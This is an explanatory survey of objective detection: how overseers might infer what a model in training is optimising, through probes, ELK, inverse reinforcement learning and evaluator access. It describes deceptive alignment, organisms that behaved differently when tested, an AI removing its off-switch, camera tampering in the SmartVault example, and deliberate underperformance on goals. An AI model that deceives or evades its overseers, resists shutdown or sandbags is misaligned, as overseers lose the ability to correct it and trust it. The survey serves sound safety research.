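# Detecting what an AI model is optimising during training from its architecture, inputs, activations and behaviour

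## The overseer, the model in training and four kinds of access

Objective detection is the attempt to use the evidence available to the people training an AI model to find out which outcome the model steers towards, before it brings that outcome about. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Detection is needed because developers write the *training objective*, a formula that scores the model's outputs during training, but not the criterion the trained model uses to choose between actions. Training produces that criterion, and developers have to discover it afterwards.

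The models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple calculations. Its *weights* are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the score. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

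Colognese and Jose (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, gave a working definition of the unknown criterion. Any agent needs an *action-selection mechanism*, whatever part of it turns its picture of the situation into a choice of action. That mechanism must distinguish actions that lead to the target outcome from actions that do not, and the criterion it uses is the agent's *internal objective*. In a thermostat, this is the stored value of the desired temperature. In a chess engine that searches through possible moves, it is the function that scores positions. Colognese and Jose concede that "criterion" and "action-selection mechanism" are fuzzy terms that fit some systems better than others. In a large neural network, the criterion is not labelled and may be spread over many parts of the network.

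A good training score is not enough to identify a model's internal objective. Suppose the training score of a model f is the average of a per-example score s(x, f(x)) over all training inputs x. If a second model g gives the same output as f on every training input, then s(x, g(x)) = s(x, f(x)) for each x, and the two models have the same training score, however they behave on other inputs. Which of them training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

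One way this goes wrong is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Colognese and Jose worked with a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Its training rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. In later mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse navigated as skilfully as before, but it fairly consistently ran to the corner and ignored the cheese.

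*Deceptive alignment* is the more troubling case, in which a model behaves as intended during training because doing so serves a different goal. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* opens with an example of similar behaviour from 2000. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. Each time a mutation occurred, his program paused the simulation, timed the new organism's replication in a separate test environment, and deleted the organism if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms eventually evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and resumed after release. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any plan to mislead. A deceptively aligned model would instead behave well because it had worked out that it was in training and that bad behaviour would lead the developer to change it.

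### What the overseer sees and can do

Colognese's 2023 model of oversight has two parties. One is an agent that observes its environment and reliably selects actions that push it towards a set of target states. This reliability makes the agent potentially dangerous. Colognese often also assumes that the agent has an internal model of the world and can plan, arguing that an advanced agent needs both in order to pursue goals competently over long periods in a complicated environment.

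The *overseer* is the person, team or system that monitors the agent. It has preferences about how things turn out. It can observe the environment, the agent's behaviour and the agent's internals, and it can act on the agent by shutting it down or training it further. The overseer succeeds if it identifies the agent's target, compares that target with its own preferences, and intervenes before the target is realised.

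The timing of detection matters because some outcomes would leave the overseer unable to respond. Colognese and Jose give the example of an AI that sets out to remove its own off-switch. Once it has succeeded, correctly identifying its objective is of little use. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on how to control the motivations of advanced AI, calls the general difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer cannot check whether a model would turn down a real chance to seize control without giving it that chance, and if the model takes it, the developer cannot try again. Early detection is possible in principle because an agent must use information about its target (*target information*) to choose actions that lead there, so the information exists before the outcome does. How far this argument holds for neural networks is a separate question.

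The overseer may also face an earlier deadline. Colognese accepts that a sufficiently capable deceptive model might be able to hide its objective from inspection. On his account, the overseer would then have to detect the deceptive objective before the model hides it, so the scheme includes monitoring during training as well as at the end.

### The four kinds of access

Against a model that may come to outmatch it, the overseer has an advantage, which Colognese and Jose sum up in four kinds of access:

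- **Architecture**: the plan of the network, meaning which kinds of layer it has, in what order, and what connects to what.
- **Inputs**: everything the model receives, such as images, text or readings from sensors.
- **Activations**: the numbers inside the network while it processes those inputs. Colognese counts the weights among the observable internals as well.
- **Behaviour**: what the model does in training. The *behaviour log* is the record of this, including any reasoning the model writes out.

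Researchers call access that includes weights and activations *white-box*, and access to inputs and outputs alone *black-box*.

White-box access allows two tools that recur throughout the subject, probes and causal interventions. A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a fact from activations, such as where an object lies in an image. If the probe does well, the activations contain the fact in a form that a simple predictor can pick up, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can make a *causal intervention*, changing an activation or a weight and observing whether behaviour changes as predicted. Colognese and Jose tried probes on maze-solving networks, with some success, but they had no method for locating the action-selection mechanism inside a network. Their claim about the four kinds of access therefore concerns what an overseer has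 to work with, and does not imply that anyone yet knows how to infer reliably from it what a model is optimising.

Their account also gives all four kinds of access to a single overseer, but in practice access is unevenly spread among overseers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The arrangements since then differ between companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that the six METR staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but cannot see model architecture or customer data. Even Anthropic's fullest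 tier of outside access therefore excludes architecture, one of the four kinds.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Depending on what each evaluation needs, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to a company list that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyse model internals. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the September pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint and points out that OpenAI often approves the assessing teams' members or chooses which staff they may speak to.

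Auditors who stay outside a company have had much less information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and so saw nothing of how the model had developed. The table shows the typical position of each party.

| | Architecture | Inputs | Weights and activations | Behaviour |
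|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full knowledge | All training data and environments | Every saved checkpoint, on any input | Full log of training and internal use |
| Evaluator working inside a laboratory | Off limits at Anthropic; source code at OpenAI, as needed | Training and evaluation data at OpenAI, as needed; no customer data at Anthropic | Checkpoints at OpenAI, as needed; Goodfire analyses internals | Monitoring systems at OpenAI, as needed; internal systems at Anthropic |
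| Outside auditor | Usually only what the developer publishes | The auditor's own tests | Usually none | Outputs of a model close to release |
| Ordinary user | Only what the developer publishes | The user's own prompts | None, unless the developer releases the weights | The user's own sessions |

### Four uses for a detected objective

Colognese and Jose propose four ways an overseer could use a model's objective once it has found it. The overseer could rate the objective itself, rather than only the outputs, and feed that rating into training. It could stop the model before a dangerous action. If the model contains a general search procedure that takes a target as one of its inputs, the overseer could replace the target with a better one. And if the overseer can find the information that makes up the objective but can't interpret it, it could still monitor that information for changes.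 If the information changed markedly in a model that had so far pursued a good target, the overseer would shut the model down and investigate by other means.

Of these uses, the alarm requires the least knowledge, since the overseer needs only a trusted starting point and a way to notice change. Overwriting the target requires the most, because the overseer must know exactly where the target is and how the network encodes it. It also requires the network to have a separable search procedure, which is a strong assumption. Feeding the rating into training has a drawback that the other uses avoid, because training favours any change in the weights that earns a better rating, whether the change improves the objective or fools the detector.

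### Informed oversight and eliciting latent knowledge

The idea of rating a model with the help of its internals goes back to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer trains an agent by rating each action it proposes. The overseer cannot see U(a), the true value of action a, so it gives the reward r = E[U(a)], its best estimate given what it believes. An agent that maximises this reward picks the action the overseer believes is best. This works well as long as the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. But an agent asked to write an original story might copy a passage from an obscure book. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent may miss the plagiarism and reward it, because it cannot search every book.

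Christiano asks that the overseer be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. This is demanding, but less so than understanding the agent's whole computation. One attempted solution is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes along with its action. The reference entry *informed oversight* notes a drawback, which is that the overseer must then understand something about the agent's architecture. That early proposal already includes two of the four kinds of access, to the agent's internals and to the architecture needed to make sense of them.

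*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the problem concrete with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage that model would rate highly. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to find a training method that makes the model report such facts.

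The obvious method is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two have identical loss because they give the same answers on the training cases, and they differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to see. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

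Colognese and Jose present objective detection, in its most basic form, as a substitute for a solution to ELK. The overseer would read out only the part of the model's knowledge that makes up its objective, which they hope is enough for strong oversight. This is a much narrower task than solving ELK, and it would catch a model that had adopted a goal of its own.

The SmartVault also shows what the narrower request leaves out. Its developer built the search procedure and already knows that it selects for footage people would rate highly. Reading that objective would not tell the developer whether someone has tampered with the camera. A narrower question is also not always easier to check. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about plain facts in the room, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and avoided claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. Objective detection asks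 about what the AI is trying to do, and an overseer cannot check the answer by direct observation, as they could with the diamond.

### Detecting an objective and judging it

An overseer that correctly identifies a model's objective must still decide whether the outcome would be good. Colognese treats this as a further problem, close to *outer alignment*, which means choosing an objective that would be good if a model really pursued it. He argues that, in an idealised setting, an overseer keeps control of the models it trains if it can detect all of their objectives, evaluate the outcomes those objectives point to, and shut down or modify any model whose objective is unacceptable. The argument is sound in that setting, but it assumes abilities that are hard to get.

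He names several ways the second ability could fail while the first works. A model may represent its target in terms too foreign for anyone to translate into a description of the outcome. The criterion may also contain too little information, since what is enough to choose between actions need not describe everything those actions would cause. An overseer might ask a predictive model for help and get a picture of happy people, with no sign that someone had forced them to look happy. The overseer would then need the camera facts after all, and a solution to ELK would help.

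Judging objectives can also be a matter of authority rather than knowledge. In the discussion beneath *High-level interpretability*, a reply to a question about policy said that even with ideal detection, governments would still have to regulate which objectives developers may give an AI. Colognese's fallback for the harder cases is to let a model run only while it pursues objectives that the overseer can both read and evaluate as good, and to shut it down as soon as it takes up one that the overseer cannot evaluate. The overseer then has much less to judge, but useful AI is limited to objectives simple enough for the overseer to assess.

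## Whether an objective must leave a trace inside the model

The hope of early detection rests on the claim that a model cannot steer towards an outcome without holding some information about it. Colognese's argument for this claim has four steps:

1. The agent reliably brings about its target from many different starting situations.
2. To do so, it must pick actions that lead to the target over actions that do not.
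3. A mechanism can make that choice only by using information about the target.
4. It uses the information when it selects actions, so the information exists inside the agent before the target comes about.

The first step needs a qualification, because some environments produce the outcome whatever the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole where the cheese should be. The mouse always ends up in the hole, whichever way it moves, and needs to know nothing about the hole to get there.

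The second step can also fail if the agent has unlimited time. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) describes a world of three states. The first two look identical to the agent, but it must take a different action in each to reach the third. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation never reaches the third state, while one that acts at random reaches it with probability one, even though nothing inside it relates to that state. The argument must therefore also assume that the agent reaches its target more often, or sooner, than it would if its choices had nothing to do with the target. Any agent worth worrying about meets this condition, so the argument still applies to it.

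The third step is sound but establishes little, because "information about the target" can mean any feature of the agent that affects which outcome it steers towards. It does not follow that this feature sits in one place, that anyone could read it, or that it is separate from the agent's other knowledge. Some of the information may also lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. An overseer who read "yellow" in the mouse's brain would also have to know what is yellow in the grid to identify the target.

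In the fourth step, the information must come before the action that depends on it, but perhaps only just before. An agent that decides one move at a time may hold only the information it needs for the next move, so the overseer's warning time depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

### Two small agents worked through

Colognese designed two simple agents on paper to see what form target information might take. The first is a thermostat that turns on a radiator when the room is at or below the target temperature and air conditioning when it is above. It is a network with one input, the room temperature T, and two hidden units. For a target of 20 degrees, the units compute

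h1 = ReLU(20 − T) and h2 = ReLU(T − 20),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The two outputs equal h1 and h2. If the first is at least as large as the second, the radiator comes on, and otherwise the air conditioning does. At 17 degrees the outputs are 3 and 0, so the radiator comes on. At 23 degrees they are 0 and 3, and the air conditioning comes on.

Each hidden unit multiplies the temperature by a weight and adds a constant, called the *bias*. The weights here are −1 and 1 and the biases are 20 and −20, so the target of 20 degrees is visible in the biases. Multiplying the input weights and biases by 5 and dividing the output weights by 5 changes the first unit to ReLU(100 − 5T). At 17 degrees this gives 15, which the output weight of 1/5 brings back to 3. The thermostat behaves the same at every temperature, but its biases are now 100 and −100, and the target appears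 only in the ratio of bias to weight, 100/5 = 20.

Any positive factor would work, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. Infinitely many networks with different numbers therefore implement this thermostat, and larger networks can vary in many more ways. The equation fails for a negative factor, which reverses the temperatures that switch a unit on. With a factor of −1 on both units, the outputs at 17 degrees change from 3 and 0 to 0 and −3. This thermostat still picks the right action because the gap between its outputs happens to stay the same, but in general a network's behaviour would change.

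Activations present the same difficulty. At 17 degrees, the first unit's activation is 3 in one version of the network and 15 in the other. To find the target in the second version, an overseer needs another reading, such as 10 at 18 degrees. The activation falls by 5 per degree, so it reaches zero at 20 degrees, which is the target.

The thermostat also shows how a target can merge with a belief. Suppose its thermometer reads two degrees low, so the network receives T − 2. The first unit then computes ReLU(20 − (T − 2)), which equals ReLU(22 − T). A thermostat with a target of 20 and this faulty reading therefore behaves the same as one with a target of 22 and an accurate reading. If the error arose inside a trained network, training could fold it into the bias, and the weights would not show which description was right. Either description would be enough for an overseer who only wanted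 to predict the room's temperature.

Colognese's second agent steers a mouse to a yellow star in a maze that also contains a red gem. It considers every sequence of moves up to a fixed length and predicts where each would lead, using a *world model*, an internal means of predicting what follows from an action. It then scores each predicted outcome with a value function and carries out the sequence with the highest score. The value function is

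V = −(|mx − sx| + |my − sy|),

where (mx, my) is the mouse's position and (sx, sy) the star's. If the star is at (4, 3), a plan that ends at (1, 1) scores −(3 + 2) = −5, a plan that ends at (4, 1) scores −2, and a plan that ends on the star scores 0, the maximum.

The agent is given the star's coordinates with each maze, and its weights only determine how V combines them with the mouse's coordinates, so no single weight contains the target. To recover the target, an overseer could search for the states that V scores highest, and would find that the mouse is on the star in all of them. But the overseer first has to find where the network computes V and recognise it as a value function, which Colognese expects to be the hardest step. The overseer also needs to know whether the agent prefers high or low scores. If the network instead computed the distance to the star and chose the plan with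 the lowest result, a search for the highest score would return states in which the mouse is as far from the star as possible.

In this agent the target is at least separate from the world model. Swapping the weights on the star's and the gem's coordinates would send the mouse to the gem without changing its predictions. However, Colognese designed this separation. He built neither of his two example agents and warns that his conclusions lean heavily on them. The necessity argument doesn't imply that training would produce the same separation.

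### Planners and habits

A mouse could also reach the star without evaluating any outcomes. If training always used one maze, with the star at (4, 3), a table giving one move for each square would bring the mouse to the star from anywhere. The table contains information about the target, since all the moves lead to it, but it has no value function. To find the target, an overseer would have to follow the moves from square to square, which amounts to running the policy and watching where it goes.

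If a mouse acts from a table, "its objective is to reach the star" only summarises its habits, and the summary may stop being accurate when the maze changes. The mouse walks into the wall if someone blocks a corridor, and goes to the old square if someone moves the star. A mouse that plans looks for another route in the first case and goes to the star's new position in the second.

Jose took up this possibility after the failed experiment he describes in *Trying to isolate objectives*. He trained a network for a long time on one reward, then trained it on a second reward in the same environment. Since the network already knew the environment, he hoped that the resulting change in its weights would mostly reflect a change of objective. He subtracted that change from the original network's weights and retrained the network briefly to restore its competence. He expected it to avoid the second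 reward, but it showed no tendency to do so. Jose concluded that he had wrongly assumed both that the network worked out its actions afresh from an objective and a world model, and that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the objective.

He suggests that a trained network might instead have no explicit objective, only a collection of habits that different contexts activate, which alignment researchers call *shards*. Or it might contain a pointer to something in its environment that determines what it pursues. The overseer would then need to identify both the pointer and what it points to.

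Jose is inclined to think that a model capable of long-term deceptive planning would need an explicit objective, because planning requires some standard for comparing outcomes. If he is right, the necessity argument is strongest for the models that matter most, and small networks are poorly suited to testing it. One commenter on his post agrees that simple habits should suffice until a network has an internal search process. Another doubts that capable agents need an explicit objective, arguing that people are general and powerful even though their brains have no obvious part that holds their motivation, apart from the system that trained them.

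One language model shows signs of both kinds of mechanism. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to navigate text mazes to a marked goal square. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was not relying on particular layouts. Yet in mazes with a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which looks like a habit competing with the assigned goal.

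In the same experiment, a probe located the goal to within two squares on average, even in mazes of 15 by 15 squares. But the information was not in a simple form. On mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe identified the contents of only 39% of squares, compared with 76% for a non-linear probe. Altering activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's choice of action. The choice changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, at the positions representing the maze or just before the action. So an overseer may be able to read the target from a single layer without being able to change it by altering that layer alone.

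Their attempt to decode the model's plans from its activations bears on how much warning an overseer would get. The best decoder predicted the next action correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. None got the first five actions right in more than about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore carried information about later moves, though not much that these decoders could recover. The prompt also gave the goal's location, so the probes found the model's record of an instruction, which is easier to look for than a goal it had acquired in training without anyone's knowledge.

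### Whether a goal is a real property of a system

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective fact about what goals a system has. They argue that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well the system fits the observer's chosen framework, rather than an underlying property of the system.

Their first reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. You can always add another condition to the description of its goal, and there is no general way to decide which description is right. Their second reason is that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, even within one system, so a probe that detects the goal in one network may not detect it in another.

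To illustrate the second point, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. With enough networks for a meaningful test, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, which is a large conclusion to draw from this result. They acknowledge that the classifiers themselves may be at fault. In the thermostat, for example, the same target can appear as 20 or as 100, and only the relation between weight and bias stays fixed, so a classifier could miss it. The classifiers also had no data on how the networks responded to inputs. An overseer with full access could run each network on examples from both tasks and see how it handled them.

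Work on simple control systems also supports the first point. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count a system as a successful regulator if there is a set of states that it never leaves once inside, and all of those states lie within a "good set" that an observer has chosen. A thermostat that passes this test when the good set is all states between 19 and 25 degrees also passes it for 15 to 30, because the wider range contains the narrower one. Successful regulation therefore does not determine which range is the goal. Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer supplies the goal, and that different observers may supply different ones. They do not consider the choice arbitrary, because the patterns of behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real.

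For an overseer's practical purposes, a description of a goal need only predict what the system will do in new situations. The maze-solving mouse in the previous section fitted two descriptions during training, "goes to the cheese" and "goes to the corner". Once the cheese was elsewhere, the descriptions gave different predictions, and the mouse's behaviour showed which was correct. Whether it also had some further objective in going to the corner matters only if the answer would change a prediction the overseer cares about. A commenter on Jose's post similarly asks researchers to tie claims about internal objectives to falsifiable predictions about generalisation.

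Arghal and colleagues offer a partial example of such predictions. They used a probe to decode the maze from the model's activations, and found that on average 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the true maze would have been correct in the decoded one. Much of the apparent failure to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze. Across all moves, though, the true maze predicted the model's choices somewhat better than the decoded maze did, so the decoded maze was useful mainly for explaining errors.

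Rajcic and Søgaard accept the practical reply as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. The reply still faces the difficulty Carlsmith describes. Two descriptions of a model's goal may agree in every situation that is safe to create and differ only in situations that are too dangerous to test.

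### What general agents must know about the world

People have tried to prove something like the necessity argument since at least 1970, when the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any successful controller, or regulator, must model what it controls. Their proof falls short of that claim. Virgo and colleagues point out that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. The "model" can also be empty, since even a regulator that takes the same action in every state counts as having one.

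A more recent version uses the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) compares the world's output with the regulator switched on and off. If switching it on shortens the shortest program for that output by Δ bits, the world and the regulator very probably share information. The probability that they share less than Δ − k bits is at most a constant times 2^(−k), so this bound halves with each additional missing bit. The regulator need not contain a working replica of the world. This is a rigorous result related to the third step above, but the shared information is about the world in general and does not identify a target. A room held at 20 degrees and a room held at 25 degrees both produce a very regular temperature record, so this measure of a regulator's success would not distinguish them.

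The theorem most relevant to advanced AI is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). A world model here is an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two available actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. It is given goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", and a goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

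Under these assumptions, anyone who can put goals to the agent can recover each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001, so agents that succeed at longer tasks must contain more accurate models, even if they fail fairly often.

The method recovers a hidden probability without looking inside the agent, by offering it a choice between two bets. Suppose the agent will take action a in state s ten times, and the true chance of moving to s′ is 0.3. It may aim for "s′ follows at most r times" or for "s′ follows more than r times", and its first move commits it to one of them. With r = 2 the second bet is better, with a 62% chance of success. With r = 3 the first is better, with 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches bets at r = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts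 gives the hidden probability.

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities through its choices. They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

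Cifuentes later extended the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. He also showed that a much smaller class of goals is enough for deterministic agents, with each goal offering just two alternative sequences. In partly observed environments, goals refer to the true state of the world but the agent sees only its observations, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it.

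The theorem supports Colognese's assumption that advanced agents have world models, but it does not provide a way to recover the agent's own goal. The questioner supplies the goal each time and learns about the world from the agent's choice. Two agents could be equally good at every goal they are given, and so yield equally accurate world models, but pursue different things when no one gives them a goal. Generality makes an agent's own goal harder to identify in this respect, because an agent that can pursue any goal on request must be able to represent many goals it does not have.

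Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The guarantee also depends on the agent trying to achieve the goals it is given. A model that deliberately did badly on some of them would violate the assumption about its success rate, and the world model recovered from its choices could be wrong.

An accurate world model would still help the overseer predict the outcome of a proposed plan. But to find the goal, the overseer has to use the agent's actions and a model of its environment to infer the reward the agent appears to seek.

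## What a record of behaviour reveals about an objective

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard method for inferring a goal from actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can under a given reward function, which scores what happens at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the agent's *trajectories*, the sequences of situations it met and actions it took, and searches for reward functions that would make those actions the best available. Many reward functions usually fit, so a behaviour log is more useful the more of them it rules out.

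The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′ with some fixed probability. Its *policy* determines which action it takes in each state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

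Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that describes the whole set of candidates. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for arriving in each state, P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, and P_π contains those for the policy. The term (I − γP_π)^(−1) R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore requires that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

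A record of behaviour can rule out little about the objective behind it. Suppose a mouse in a corridor of three squares always moves right and then stays at the right-hand end. Each step at that end is worth 1, so with a discount factor γ of 0.8, staying there is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This behaviour fits a mouse that values only the right-hand end, but it also fits one that gets 0.7 for each step on the left-hand square. For the second mouse, leaving the left-hand square at once is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, while waiting one more step is worth 0.7 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.9, so it leaves. An overseer who concluded that this mouse cared only about the right-hand end would wrongly predict what it would do if someone blocked the corridor.

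A reward of zero everywhere also fits every log, because it makes all actions equally good.

### Rewards that no log can tell apart

Some of the ambiguity remains however much the overseer observes. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting over that step reduces the loss to the same size as the gain, so the two cancel. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains over the whole trajectory, where s₀ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy that starts at s₀, so all policies rank the same under r and r′. This change of reward is called *potential shaping*.

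For example, suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the trial, and γ is again 0.8. Let the potential be 1 on squares one move from the cheese, 0.8 at two moves, 0.64 at three, and 0 once the trial is over. Under r′, every move along the shortest path earns nothing, including the last (1 + 0 − 1 = 0). A step away from the cheese, from two moves to three, earns 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.288. A mouse rewarded for reaching the cheese therefore behaves exactly like one that gets nothing for reaching it but is penalised for moves off the shortest path.

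*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and examines which later uses of the reward this ambiguity affects. Shaping is harmless if an overseer only wants to predict what an optimal agent will do, because the agent behaves the same way under the original and the shaped reward. But it is a problem if the overseer wants to judge whether the reward itself is acceptable, since they might accept "wants cheese" and reject "dislikes wrong turns", or the reverse.

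### Inferring preferences and rationality together

So far we have assumed that the agent acts optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats a policy π as the output of a *planner* p applied to a reward R, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases, and an observer has to infer both p and R from π.

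Any reward at all then fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π. For a mouse that runs to the cheese, Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three unhelpful explanations:

- The mouse takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for everything else.
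- The mouse takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The mouse ignores rewards, and all rewards are zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three above, however contrived they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be turned into the policy by running the planner on the reward, which adds very little code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. All three explanations can be built from the policy with a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases will probably be longer, and it has a mirror image of similar length in which the person has the opposite wishes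 and plans against them. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires assumptions about its planner or its reward that observation cannot supply. They were writing about humans, and an overseer of an AI model is somewhat better placed. The model was trained until it scored well, so it is hard to believe that it plans backwards, choosing the actions that serve its goals worst. The overseer can also look for the planner inside the network. The ambiguity still matters when a model's abilities are changing. A mouse that likes cheese and plans well behaves the same way now as one that hates cheese and plans backwards. If further training improved their planning without changing what they wanted,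 the first would reach the cheese sooner and the second would start to avoid it.

### Choosing the environments

If the agent is optimal, an observer who can choose the agent's environments can learn much more about its reward. In the corridor, blocking the way to the right-hand end would show whether the mouse also values the left-hand square. Amin and Singh turn this idea into a procedure for finding the reward of every state.

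The observer first uses a knockout tournament to find the state the agent values most. For each pair of states, the observer builds an environment where the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. The agent values the state it chooses at least as highly as the other. One environment can hold many such pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the observer finds where that state's value lies between the worst and the best.

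The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the two tournaments take about seven environments each and the bets take another seven, for a total of about 21. The procedure recovers the reward except for its zero point and unit, neither of which affects behaviour. It cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so it assumes this is not the case.

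Potential shaping does not undermine this result, because Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. A shaped reward also depends on the state the agent left, unless all the potentials are equal. A neural network's internal objective need not satisfy this assumption. The procedure also needs an agent that acts optimally for the same reward in every environment, an observer who sees what it would do in every state, and complete freedom to design how actions lead to outcomes. Amin and Singh themselves call this last requirement unrealistic.

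They therefore also tried a weaker experimenter, who could only add walls to 10-by-10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and algorithm setting left the estimated reward for at least one square off by more than 5. After 25 mazes that an algorithm had chosen to rule out as many possible rewards as it could, the error averaged 0.27. With randomly drawn mazes, it was at least 0.97.

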